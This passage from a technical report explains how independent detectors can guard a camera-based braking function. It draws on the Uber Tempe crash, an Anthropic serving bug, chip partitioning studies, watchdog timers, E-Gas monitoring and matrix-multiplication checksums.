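Anthropic describes an error caused by mixing two number formats. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible token, and the serving software draws one from the most likely candidates. Anthropic's models calculated the probabilities in a 16-bit format, but on Google's TPU chips the compiler converted some operations to a 32-bit format, which the chips handle faster. The 32-bit format can distinguish numbers, such as 0.601 and 0.602, that the 16-bit format rounds to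 the same value. Operations that should have identified the same token as most likely therefore sometimes identified different ones, and the most likely token could be dropped from the candidates.

Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to fix the precision problem itself and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. They did not know that the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate routine for finding the most likely tokens. After the workaround was removed, the routine sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after the routine and whether debugging tools were on.

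The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so the error was in the compiled software, not the model. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and found user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, so any bad answers from that model in the same weeks may have had other causes.

A separate configuration mistake on the TPU servers, also from 25 August, gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer. A person would spot that at once, but the software reported no error because the output was still a valid string of characters.

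### Why Anthropic's checks missed the bugs

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, its engineers tried the models by hand, and it released changes to a small group of users first. The company says that its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Random variation in benchmark scores can hide a fault. If a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly on average, its score on a 1,000-question benchmark typically varies by about 1.3 percentage points by chance. A fault that ruins 0.8 per cent of answers lowers the score by less than one point, so a single run can miss it. Repeating the benchmark many times would reduce the noise, but only a test that goes through the same routing as real requests can reveal a routing error. Anthropic has since promised to run quality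 evaluations continuously on its live systems.

The complaints were also confusing because each bug caused different symptoms, at different rates on different platforms, so the reports looked random. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in load balancing. This account comes from Anthropic itself, and outsiders cannot check the percentages.

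### Chips that compute wrongly

All the faults described so far are in software or its configuration, including the ones on Anthropic's TPU servers. A chip can also produce a wrong result from correct instructions, because of a manufacturing defect or wear. If nothing reports the error, engineers call it *silent data corruption*. Error-correcting memory protects stored numbers, but it doesn't catch a multiplication that produced the wrong result.

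The damage depends on which bit is wrong. In the usual 32-bit format, changing one bit of the number 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while changing another alters it by less than a ten-millionth. The tiny change is almost always harmless, but the huge number may make later calculations overflow and produce "not a number", a special value for undefined results. If a pedestrian's confidence score becomes "not a number", the application code's check for a score above 0.5 returns false, and the code drops the pedestrian from the list as it would a false detection such as a shadow.

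Data-centre operators have published the best-known figures. Google engineers reported in *Cores that don't count* (2021) that a few cores in ordinary processors were faulty for every several thousand machines. For AI accelerators, Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 graphics chips, and attributes six of them to silent data corruption. That is about one case per 3.5 million chip-hours, or 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which would fall in the SIL 2 range if every case were dangerous.

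The true rate in Meta's chips could be much higher, since the count leaves out undetected corruption, but many wrong results would not affect a braking decision. Car chips also endure more heat and vibration than data-centre chips and may have extra protective circuits, so the figure gives only a rough idea of scale.

In principle, engineers can easily tell a chip error from a model error by repeating the calculation on a second chip, which will give a different answer if the first chip is faulty. But some defects appear only at certain temperatures or with certain numbers, so the faulty chip may give the right answer when they retest it in a cool workshop.

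### The Uber crash

The remaining class of failure is faulty logic in the code that combines model outputs. The best-documented example is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A test operator was at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. The car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the system's data.

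The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her shortly afterwards. The system kept detecting her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
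| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It takes at least two positions to work out a direction, so after each change the software treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no known movement. When a label lasted long enough for a history to build up, the software combined that history with an assumed goal, expecting vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's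 way.

Discarding the history was a host-software error, and improving a network's weights would not have fixed it. The cause of the wrong labels is harder to identify. The system produced them by combining lidar, radar and camera data under rules that favoured certain sensors and more recent observations. A trained model, poor sensor data or the rules could therefore have caused a change of label, and the recorded sequence of labels does not show which did.

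The software was also not designed to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it continuously labelled the person a pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that system failures often result from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly and overlooking the people around it. Uber's test vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators had occasionally encountered pedestrians crossing mid-block.

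Nothing visible happened for more than four seconds. The system was designed to sound an alert and return control to the operator when it detected a fault, such as a sensor error. But it reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to step in, but the system didn't alert her when the delay began, and she had been looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. It could not, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour just before it hit the pedestrian.

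The four seconds before the delay mattered more than the delay itself, though the delay attracted much attention. Uber limited both the braking force and how quickly it could build up. A rough calculation suggests that braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only to 30 to 35 miles an hour.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and ran the crash data through a version from September 2018. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said this version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have braked in time. The new version also contained many other changes and labelled her correctly, so the test does not show how much the history fix alone helped.

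The Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic brake could detect pedestrians, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said that the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The automatic brake avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided some independent support by recreating the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90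 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded more cautiously that the factory system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash, and that switching it off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of safety.

The board also found causes outside the software. It found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and it criticised Uber for rarely checking on its operators and for an inadequate safety culture. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's warning and automatic brake switched on. It had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority.

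## What must separate a detector from the software it watches?

Uber's driving system and Volvo's automatic brake came from different companies but shared radar frequencies and a brake module. To find connections like these, engineers do a *common-cause analysis*. They list everything the braking function needs and everything its detector needs, then look for items on both lists. For each shared item, they work out how its failure would affect both. They can then give the detector its own version of the shared item, or show that the failure is harmless, for instance because the brake controller treats silence from the detector as an alarm.

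### What a detector can share

The table gives one common-cause failure for each thing the braking function and its detector might share.

| Shared item | Common-cause failure | Measure that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The camera driver writes past the end of its buffer and overwrites the detector's alarm limit | Memory protection enforced by hardware, or separate memory |
| Processor time | A runaway program occupies the processor, so neither the network nor the detector runs | Reserved time slots, or a separate processor |
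| Drivers | The camera driver hands the same old frame to both | A different driver for the detector's own sensor |
| Clock | The clock runs slow, so late frames look punctual | A second clock |
| Power | A voltage dip restarts both computers | A separate supply with its own energy reserve |
| Sensors | Mud on the lens hides a pedestrian from both | A sensor of another type, such as radar |
| Development tools | One compiler bug alters the calculations in both | A different compiler for the detector |
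| Specification | Both follow a requirement that leaves out pedestrians away from crossings | A detector requirement derived separately from the hazard |
| Training data | Neither training set includes people in wheelchairs | Separately collected and labelled data, or a detector without machine learning |
| Team | The same engineer confuses miles with kilometres in both programs | Separate teams and outside review |
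| Path to the actuators | The detector's brake command waits behind the host software's messages | A separate wire to the brake controller |

The detector also needs a separate clock, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the detector must raise an alarm when a frame is more than 100 milliseconds old, and it reads the time from the same clock as the camera software. If that clock runs at half speed, a frame that is 200 milliseconds old still passes. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels 1.4 metres in the extra 100 milliseconds.

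A tool needs checks that do not depend on it. For the dust-explosion adviser DUST-EXPERT, Bishop and colleagues considered the possibility that the program automating the interface tests might miss a fault. The defences were manual tests on a version for an older release of Windows, and tests by the Health and Safety Executive.

Two networks can share training errors even if their developers never exchange training images. Bloomfield and Rushby note that training sets are so large that developers often use another AI system to label them. If two companies use the same labelling system and it fails to label wheelchair users, both networks may learn to overlook them.

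A detector may also depend on the network's results. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a *local model*, which records where the surrounding objects are, from a *domain model*, which describes how they move. Engineers can write a reliable domain model for the detector, with correct physics for braking distances. But if the detector takes its list of pedestrians from the network, it will approve a collision course with anyone the network has missed, so it needs a local model from another source.

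Common-cause analysis can remove only the causes that engineers think of. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that there is no feasible way to validate that two systems fail independently, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret. They ask whether any test set would have included a pedestrian being thrown, as happened in an accident with a Cruise self-driving taxi. Being unable to validate independence also limits how much numerical credit a detector can be given.

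### How partitioning works

A detector that shares a computer with the host software depends on partitioning to keep the two separate. Memory partitioning relies on address translation. A program uses virtual addresses, and the processor looks up each one in that program's table to find the physical location. If the detector's memory does not appear in the host software's table, the host software cannot reach it.

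The operating system manages these tables, so they protect programs from one another but not from the operating system. On Linux, most drivers run inside the kernel, which can write to any program's memory. A *hypervisor*, a layer of software beneath the operating systems, adds a second set of tables that the kernel cannot change. The hypervisor can then confine Linux and the detector to separate *virtual machines*, each with its own block of memory.

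Systems commonly partition processor time in one of two ways. Aircraft computers that follow the ARINC 653 standard give each partition fixed slots in a repeating schedule, so a camera program that never finishes loses the processor when its slot ends. A *static partitioning hypervisor* instead gives each virtual machine its own processor cores at start-up and never reassigns them.

Input and output need their own protection, because a camera interface can write frames to memory without going through the processor. An *IOMMU*, or input/output memory management unit, translates the addresses that devices use and blocks any access outside their permitted memory (Costa, Martins and Pinto, *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention*, 2025). Without one, a faulty camera interface could overwrite the detector even if the hypervisor had confined the camera's driver. *System-Level Isolation for Mixed-Criticality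 RISC-V SoCs* (2026) evaluates related hardware checkers, which enforce access limits with a short and predictable delay.

The detector may still need data from the host. The "black channel" principle in IEC 61508 covers this case. It assumes that the connection can corrupt, lose, delay, repeat or reorder any message, so the programs at either end must provide all the protection. *Jiao* (Yen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle to a robot controller by adding a checksum, a sequence number and a timestamp to every message. These additions expose a damaged or late message, but not a wrong answer that arrives intact and on time.

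### Where partitions leak

Software running on dedicated cores can still be delayed by software on other cores. Costa and colleagues point out that static partitioning separates memory regions and devices, but the cores still share the largest cache, the main memory and the bus that connects them. *Towards Mixed-Criticality Software Architectures for Centralized HPC Platforms in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025), a literature review, cites work that is too optimistic on this point, in which dedicated cores ensure "freedom from interference", the car industry's term for successful separation.

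Even the IOMMU can cause delays. It keeps recent address translations in a small cache. On the chip that Costa and colleagues tested, this cache held 64 entries for one group of devices, and small transfers took up to 1.79 times as long when other devices competed for it.

The aviation guidance AMC 20-193 calls such a shared resource an *interference channel*, meaning hardware through which other software can change an application's behaviour or timing from what it would be if the application ran alone. Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues (2026), in *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, looked for these channels on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. They flagged the shared cache, bus and memory, as expected, but also each core's private cache. On this chip, the shared cache must hold a copy of everything in the private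 caches, so when one core fills the shared cache with new data, it can push items out of another core's private cache.

Partitioning still improves timing. Yen and colleagues measured timing errors in a robot arm whose controller had to act every millisecond. With perception software running on the same system, the worst error was 321.5 microseconds, and partitioning cut it to 32.8 microseconds. The share of cycles with an error above 50 microseconds fell from about 2 per cent to zero. These were ten-minute recordings of one normal workload, so different software on the same system might cause longer delays.

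Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, looked for the worst neighbour they could construct. Main memory consists of *banks*, which can work in parallel, but each bank can open only one row of data at a time. Switching rows takes about 60 nanoseconds on many current chips. If every request needs a new row in the same bank, and each delivers 64 bytes, the speed is:

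64 bytes / 60 nanoseconds ≈ 1.07 gigabytes per second

Newer memory has more banks, but individual banks are hardly faster. Nvidia's Jetson Orin AGX, a computer for robots and vehicles, has a peak memory speed of 204.8 gigabytes per second. When all requests went to one bank, the team measured 1.04 gigabytes per second, about 0.5% of the peak.

The team then ran a test program on one core of a Raspberry Pi 5 while programs on the other three cores wrote to a single bank. The test program took 88 times as long as it did alone. At that rate, a check that normally takes one millisecond would miss two camera frames and finish during the third. The other three programs used less than 3 per cent of the peak memory speed, so a limit on total traffic would have to be very strict to stop them.

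This is an extreme case because the test program read a large array and fetched almost everything from main memory. A small detector that keeps its data in a private cache should be affected much less, though Khelassi and colleagues' analysis shows why engineers still have to measure the effect.

Sullivan and colleagues also designed a circuit that limits each core's traffic to each memory bank separately. On a simulated processor, the circuit reduced the test program's slowdown under the same attack from about 6.2 times to 1.1 times. Ordinary programs on the restricted cores ran 5.74 times faster on average than under a single limit for the whole memory. But the circuit has to be built into the chip, so a carmaker cannot add it to a chip it has already chosen.

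Graphics chips have similar weaknesses. Software can assign their computing units to different programs. *PairSight* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this separates the small caches and registers inside the units. The large cache, the memory and the connections between them remain shared.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Runtime System for Mitigating Crossbar Port Contention on SM-Partitioned GPUs*, measured how much one program can slow another on an RTX 4090 desktop graphics card. A language model took 33.3 milliseconds per step when it ran alone. When a memory-heavy program ran on other units of the chip, each step took 65.9 milliseconds if the two programs were in separate clusters and 159.3 if they shared clusters. A braking network with the same timings would just keep up with a 30-frame-a-second camera when running alone, but would process about one frame in five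 when sharing clusters with the memory-heavy program. Nvidia's standard partitioning tool spread programs across clusters on all 14 chips the team tested, so programs are likely to share them. Keeping programs in separate clusters avoids the queue for shared memory connections, but it leaves a program with fewer connections and can make it slower.

The delay also depends on what else is running on the chip. On an A100 data-centre chip, Liu and colleagues found that operations that mostly calculate hardly slowed down, while some that used a lot of memory took more than twice as long. With the same number of computing units, the image-recognition network ResNet-50 took up to 1.31 times as long beside a larger image network as beside a language model. A carmaker that replaces the braking network would therefore have to repeat the timing tests for a detector on the same chip, even if the detector's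 code hasn't changed.

Nvidia also offers stricter partitioning, which divides the large cache and memory but allows only a few fixed configurations. The programs may still share a power budget, and *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) identifies power throttling, in which a chip slows down to stay within its limit, as another possible source of interference.

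### Three places for the detector

Suppose the detector has to flag stale camera frames and obstacles the network has missed. Engineers could put it in one of three places.

- **A process on the same operating system** is the cheapest. The detector runs as another Linux program, receives frames from the same driver and sends its brake request through the same connection.
- **A separate virtual machine** gives the detector its own core, memory and connection to the brakes. The frames still come from the Linux side, and everything runs on one chip.
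- **A separate microcontroller** is a small computer with its own processor and memory. In this version it also has its own clock, power regulator, radar and wire to the brakes.

A camera driver can overwrite memory by writing a frame that is too large for its buffer. In the same-system design, the extra data can land in the detector's memory and change the maximum frame age from 100 milliseconds to several hours. The detector then keeps running and accepts every frame. A hypervisor and IOMMU would block the write to the virtual machine. They would not protect the buffer that both sides share, but a checksum on each frame should reveal damage there. The driver has no access to the microcontroller's memory.

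The camera driver can hang while it waits for the camera. A detector that asks the same driver for the next frame also waits and never raises an alarm. A timer inside the detector helps if Linux can still run it, but a driver hang can block the whole kernel. The virtual machine has its own core and timer, so it raises the alarm when no frame arrives. It has no view of the road, however, so the radar-based fallback has to take over. The microcontroller still measures the distance to obstacles with its radar.

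A drop in the car's supply voltage lasting a few milliseconds can restart the main chip, which stops both the Linux process and the virtual machine. The microcontroller keeps working if its supply has enough stored energy, but it restarts too if it depends on the same regulator as the main chip.

A detector can fail along with the software it watches if both follow the same wrong requirement. Suppose a car's specification says to ignore pedestrians away from marked crossings. The radar correctly measures the distance to someone crossing mid-block, but the detector's microcontroller discards the reading because its requirement came from the same specification. Running the detector on a separate chip does not prevent this. Requiring it to brake for anything solid in the car's path would, wherever the detector runs, as long as its sensor picks up the person.

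| Fault | Same operating system | Separate virtual machine | Separate microcontroller and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory overwrite | Can fail silently | Survives if the hypervisor and IOMMU work | Survives |
| Driver hang | Can hang too | Survives, but receives no new frames | Survives and still measures distances |
| Power dip | Fails | Fails | Survives if its supply has a reserve |
| Wrong requirement | Fails if it shares the requirement | Fails if it shares the requirement | Fails if it shares the requirement |

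The microcontroller's advantage disappears if its messages have to pass through Linux. In *QFabric*, Bhattacharya and Chakraborty (2026) tested an Arduino UNO Q, a board with a Linux processor and a microcontroller. They ran the same small calculations on both, but the board's standard software required a Linux program to start each microcontroller calculation and relay the result. Communication alone took about 19 milliseconds per call. When higher-priority work kept Linux busy, the slowest 1 per cent of calls to the microcontroller could take 400 milliseconds or more, compared with 17 milliseconds for the same kind of work on Linux itself.

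An earlier version of the study reported that moving work to the microcontroller cut delays by 36.6 per cent. The two researchers withdrew that finding after discovering two errors, one of which was that they had compared Linux delays under load with microcontroller delays on an idle system, although the same load affects both. A common-cause analysis of the message path would have revealed the dependency. The results come from one board with its standard software and do not apply to a microcontroller that has its own radar and a direct wire to the brakes.

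A virtual machine can also have a direct connection. In Yen and colleagues' robot, an isolated partition controls the wires to the brakes and motor power, so it can stop the arm regardless of what the main controller commands. The arm can't move again until an operator confirms. The team measured how well this design protects timing, but has not yet deliberately introduced communication faults to see how many the checks catch.

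### When an attacker controls the host

An attacker who controls the host software can deliberately produce convincing evidence that everything is fine, which random faults rarely do. For example, the attacker can give the detector old pictures with new frame numbers, current timestamps and correct checksums. The attacker can also keep sending a regular "still working" signal, so receiving one doesn't prove that the component works. Checksums guard against accidental changes, but anyone who can change a message can also calculate a new checksum. A cryptographic signature is better, but only if the camera signs the frame itself and the host has no access to the key.

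A detector that shares an operating system with the software it watches can't be relied on once an attacker controls the kernel. If the detector runs in a separate virtual machine and the hypervisor is sound, its code and memory remain safe, but it still receives any frames the attacker forges. An experiment by Sullivan and colleagues suggests that the attacker may also be able to slow the detector down through shared memory.

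The separations that still hold are the ones the host cannot influence. A separate radar measures the road whatever the host reports, and a separate processor evaluates those measurements. If that processor has its own wire to the brake controller, and the controller gives the detector priority, it can act even when the host sends nothing or sends contrary commands. These protections fail if the host can install new software on the processor or change its alarm limits, so engineers have to protect the update process as carefully as the detector.

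Attackers can also deceive the sensors without breaking into the computer. Bloomfield and Rushby describe patterns on road signs that make image classifiers misclassify them, and some altered images can cause errors in many classifiers. A second image classifier on a separate chip might make the same mistake, so a sensor that works on a different principle offers better protection.

### What separation costs

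Separate hardware adds parts, wiring and weight, and each extra part can break. Yen and colleagues say that robot makers used to put motor control and perception on separate computers, but that this becomes impractical as robots gain more sensors. Separate hardware also adds cost. If a microcontroller, radar and cables added 50 dollars to each car (an invented figure), a million cars would cost 50 million dollars more.

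Designers are often under pressure to remove sensors rather than add them. The rotor network that Scholz and colleagues studied was justified by the saving from removing a position sensor, and putting the sensor back as an independent check would give up that saving.

A virtual machine needs no extra chip, but isolating it well reduces performance. *Mosaic* (2026) reports that protecting an urgent program on a shared graphics chip can require slowing the other programs so much that sharing no longer saves money. Engineers also have to find and measure the interference channels, often without full documentation. Khelassi and colleagues, for example, modelled the Raspberry Pi's graphics processor as a single block, partly because they lacked details of its design. Evidence about interference matters because standards allow the host software a lower integrity level than the detector only if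 the two are sufficiently separate.

Separate chips need not add much delay. Bhattacharya and Chakraborty cite measurements on another platform, where processors signalled each other through shared memory in under a microsecond. Most of the 19 milliseconds on the Arduino board therefore comes from its communication software and links. A detector with its own sensor and wire can avoid both.

Separate teams can build layers that differ in unintended ways. Bloomfield and Rushby say that these differences can trigger needless interventions, so engineers must design layered protection as a whole. The braking team and the detector team therefore have to agree on when the detector may intervene, without copying each other's assumptions about what counts as an obstacle.

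For the braking function, the design with a separate microcontroller and radar offers the best protection of the three. Many cars already have a radar for cruise control. The detector could use that radar, which would cost much less than fitting another, as long as the signal does not pass through the camera's computer.

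## How can a detector catch crashes, delays and corrupted computation?

A detector on its own microcontroller can most easily check whether the camera software is running, whether its data is recent and undamaged, and whether the chip did the arithmetic correctly. These checks test how the computer produced its answer, so engineers can build them without designing the detector to recognize pedestrians.

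### Watchdog timers

A *watchdog* is a hardware timer that counts down, and the software must reset it before it reaches zero. Suppose the braking function resets a 100-millisecond watchdog after every camera frame, or about every 33 milliseconds. If the software hangs, the resets stop, and within 100 milliseconds the watchdog restarts the computer or disconnects it from the brakes.

Each watchdog reset should depend on a sign of progress from every program in the chain. In the memory-leak example, the application code kept running after the network's program had stopped. If the application code alone reset the watchdog, the timer would never run out.

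A simple watchdog also can't detect resets that come too often. A program stuck in a short loop that contains the reset command may send it thousands of times a second. A *windowed watchdog* accepts a reset only within a set interval, such as 25 to 45 milliseconds after the previous one.

Well-timed resets prove little about whether the processor calculates correctly. A *question-and-answer watchdog* tests this by sending the software a changing number, from which the software must calculate the right answer in time. Engineers can spread the calculation over several programs. Suppose the number is 5, the camera driver multiplies it by 3, the network program adds 4, and the application code doubles the result. The right answer is 38, but if the network program doesn't run, the watchdog receives 30. Real systems use more complicated calculations and many questions, so a stuck program can't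 pass by repeating an old answer. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) uses this method between a self-driving car's controllers because it covers memory and processor faults that a regular "still working" signal does not.

Software can do some of this monitoring in finer detail. AUTOSAR, a partnership that standardises vehicle software, specifies three kinds of supervision. *Alive supervision* counts how often a program reports in a given period, and *deadline supervision* measures the time between two points in the program. *Logical supervision* checks that the program reaches its checkpoints in a permitted order. Deadline supervision would catch a network that takes too long per frame because the chip is hot.

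### Counters, timestamps and checksums

A program can run on time and still receive bad data. The sender can protect each message with a counter, a timestamp and a checksum, as Yen and colleagues did in their robot controller. The counter rises by one with every message, and the timestamp records when the camera took the picture. The sender calculates the checksum, a number, from the message's contents, and the receiver recalculates it and compares the two results.

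Vehicles commonly use a *cyclic redundancy check*, in which the checksum is the remainder of a division. In a decimal version, the sender might divide the message 4,215 by 97 and transmit the remainder, 44, along with the message. If interference changes the message to 4,315, the receiver divides by 97, gets a remainder of 47 and rejects the message. The real method divides long binary numbers under a special rule. With a 32-bit checksum, randomly garbled data passes about once in four billion times.

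| What happens | Counter | Timestamp | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver hands over an old message again | Alarm | Alarm once the frame is too old | Pass |
| A frame gets lost | Alarm | Pass | Pass |
| Frames wait in a long queue | Pass | Alarm | Pass |
| Interference changes some pixels | Pass | Pass | Alarm |
| The preparation code swaps red and blue | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The swapped colours pass because the preparation code calculates the checksum from the wrong picture. The timestamp is useful only if the camera sets it. If the driver program stamps each frame when handing it over, a frame that has waited five seconds looks new.

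These checks belong on every connection. *Heterogeneous Runtime Verification of Safety Critical Cyber Physical Systems* (2020) tested an emergency-braking controller on one chip with monitors on another, and fed the sensor data straight to the controller. In real cars, the data crosses a shared network, which according to the study also needs a monitor for delays.

Counters can also catch faults that statistical methods miss. Scholz and colleagues tried four statistical detectors of unusual inputs on their rotor network, and none flagged inputs that briefly froze or dropped to zero. They accepted this because the faults affected only about 1 per cent of the data and the network coped with them. If a sender repeats its last message instead of sending a new reading, a counter exposes the fault at the first repeat.

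### The E-Gas concept

Carmakers needed to combine such checks when electronics replaced the cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine. A group of German manufacturers standardised a design called *E-Gas*. Its main aim is to prevent unintended acceleration, which *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019) lists as an ASIL B hazard, whereas missing acceleration is only QM. The design's three levels would carry over to the braking function roughly as follows.

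| Level | Engine controller | Braking function |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Function | Turns the pedal position into engine torque and checks its own sensors | The camera driver, network and application code decide when to brake |
| 2. Function monitoring | Works out how much torque the pedal position permits and compares it with the actual torque | A small program checks the age of the frames and whether the brake command is plausible |
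| 3. Controller monitoring | A separate chip questions the controller and can shut off the torque | A separate microcontroller questions the processor that runs Level 2 and can disconnect the brake command |

Level 3 is necessary because Levels 1 and 2 may run on the same controller, where a processor that miscalculates can corrupt the results of both. Texas Instruments documents a version for one of its microcontrollers that runs Levels 1 and 2 on two different processing units on the chip and uses an external monitor for Level 3. This design is cheaper than duplicating the whole controller.

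According to *EGAS Architecture Concept*, an engineer's account of the guidelines, the sender of a message is responsible for its content, and the receiver checks that the message was transmitted correctly and is current. The system must also test its shut-off paths in every driving cycle, because a switch stuck closed would otherwise go unnoticed until it was needed.

The guidelines also distinguish an "assumed" defect from a "confirmed" one. A guard might wait for three consecutive bad frames before it intervenes, which prevents false alarms from a single glitch but delays the reaction by 100 milliseconds. The system reacts in stages, and might first restart one program, then the processor, then the whole controller. It may stop the engine only when no milder reaction keeps the car controllable.

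E-Gas can respond to a failure by cutting engine power because the car can still steer and brake without it. *EGAS Architecture Concept* recommends the design for ASIL B and below, and suggests that self-driving functions, which must keep working after a failure, should borrow from aircraft design. For the braking function, disconnecting the network prevents false braking but leaves pedestrians unprotected unless the radar takes over.

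Level 3 can also miss errors in a neural network's computation, because it tests the ordinary processor that runs the monitoring program with questions, while the network runs on an accelerator. The accelerator can miscalculate even when the processor answers every question correctly, so the accelerator needs its own tests.

### Stored test inputs

The simplest such test gives the accelerator a picture for which engineers have stored the correct output. For example, the network could process a street scene once a second, between camera frames, and the detector could compare the result with the stored output. A difference can reveal damaged weights, a chip defect, the wrong model file or a faulty library update. Bishop and colleagues listed test inputs among the defences against SOUP lock-ups, and comparing the output with a stored answer allows the method to detect wrong results too.

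The choice of stored answer determines how strict the test can be. Scholz and colleagues allowed their rotor network's outputs to change by about 0.017 during conversion for the chip, so a test against the original model would have to accept errors of that size. If the stored answer comes from the converted model on a healthy chip, the test can require an exact match, as long as the chip always gives the same result for the same calculation. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, checked this on an Nvidia Tesla T4 graphics chip and got identical results on repeated runs of all 44 test cases. Khosla warns that the finding applies only to that combination of chip and software.

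Testing the chip with one stored picture uses only one set of numbers and misses defects that appear only with others, so engineers can rotate through several pictures. The test picture also has to be processed the same way as live data. Anthropic's faulty routine for choosing tokens failed only in certain configurations, and a test under any other configuration would have passed. The software needs to label test results as tests, or the car will brake for a pedestrian in the stored picture.

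Timing is a bigger weakness. If a fault appears just after a test, the next test comes a second later, which can be too late to brake. A brief error may also be over by then. Stored tests are therefore best at finding permanent faults before they matter, for example by running when the car starts.

### Running the network twice

Cosmic rays and other radiation can flip a bit in a single calculation and leave no trace. To catch such errors, the software can run the network twice on every frame and compare the outputs. If they differ, it can discard the frame, losing 33 milliseconds, or run the network a third time and use the majority output.

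Running a computation twice on one chip and comparing the outputs catches only errors that don't repeat, and a manufacturing defect may produce the same wrong number both times. A second chip would expose the defect, but a compiler bug would still affect both chips if they run the same compiled code. Using different compilers reduces that risk, but the compiled versions round differently, so their outputs no longer match exactly. One version may give a distant pedestrian a confidence of 0.501 and the other 0.499, and only the first would pass a threshold of 0.5.

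The main objection to running a network twice is the extra computation. A network that needs 20 milliseconds per frame can't run twice in a 33-millisecond frame interval. In *V-ABFT*, Gao, Hua and Chen (2026) put the overhead of duplication at more than 200 per cent, but they show no measurement for it. One extra run should in principle add about 100 per cent, plus the comparison. Repeating only every tenth frame would cut that to about 10 per cent. It would usually reveal a permanent defect within a third of a second if the second run uses another chip, but it would miss nine in ten single-frame errors.

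### Checksums for matrix multiplication

A cheaper method checks the arithmetic without repeating it. Most of a neural network's arithmetic consists of multiplying *matrices*, or tables of numbers, and the sums of their columns have a useful property. Huang and Abraham introduced the method in 1984 under the name *algorithm-based fault tolerance*. Take these two matrices:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]  
B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

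Each entry of the product combines a row of A with a column of B. The top left entry is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19, and the whole product is:

A × B = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

For the check, the software first adds up the columns of A, which gives [4, 6]. It multiplies this single row by B:

[4×5 + 6×7, 4×6 + 6×8] = [62, 72]

Then it adds up the columns of the product:

[19 + 43, 22 + 50] = [62, 72]

The results agree because adding the rows before multiplying gives the same sums as adding them afterwards. If one flipped bit changes the 50 to 54, the product's column sums become [62, 76], and the mismatch of 4 shows that the second column contains an error.

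A second checksum can locate the error. Gao and colleagues describe a version that multiplies each entry in a column by its row number before adding. Here, the first row of A counts once and the second row twice, which gives [7, 10], and multiplying this by B gives [105, 122]. The corrupted product gives [19 + 2×43, 22 + 2×54] = [105, 130], so the second column is off by 8. Dividing 8 by the first checksum's mismatch of 4 gives 2, so the error is in the second row, and subtracting 4 from the corrupted 54 restores the correct value of 50. This works only if the column contains a single error. If there are several, the division may give the wrong row, so for a safety function it is better to repeat the multiplication.

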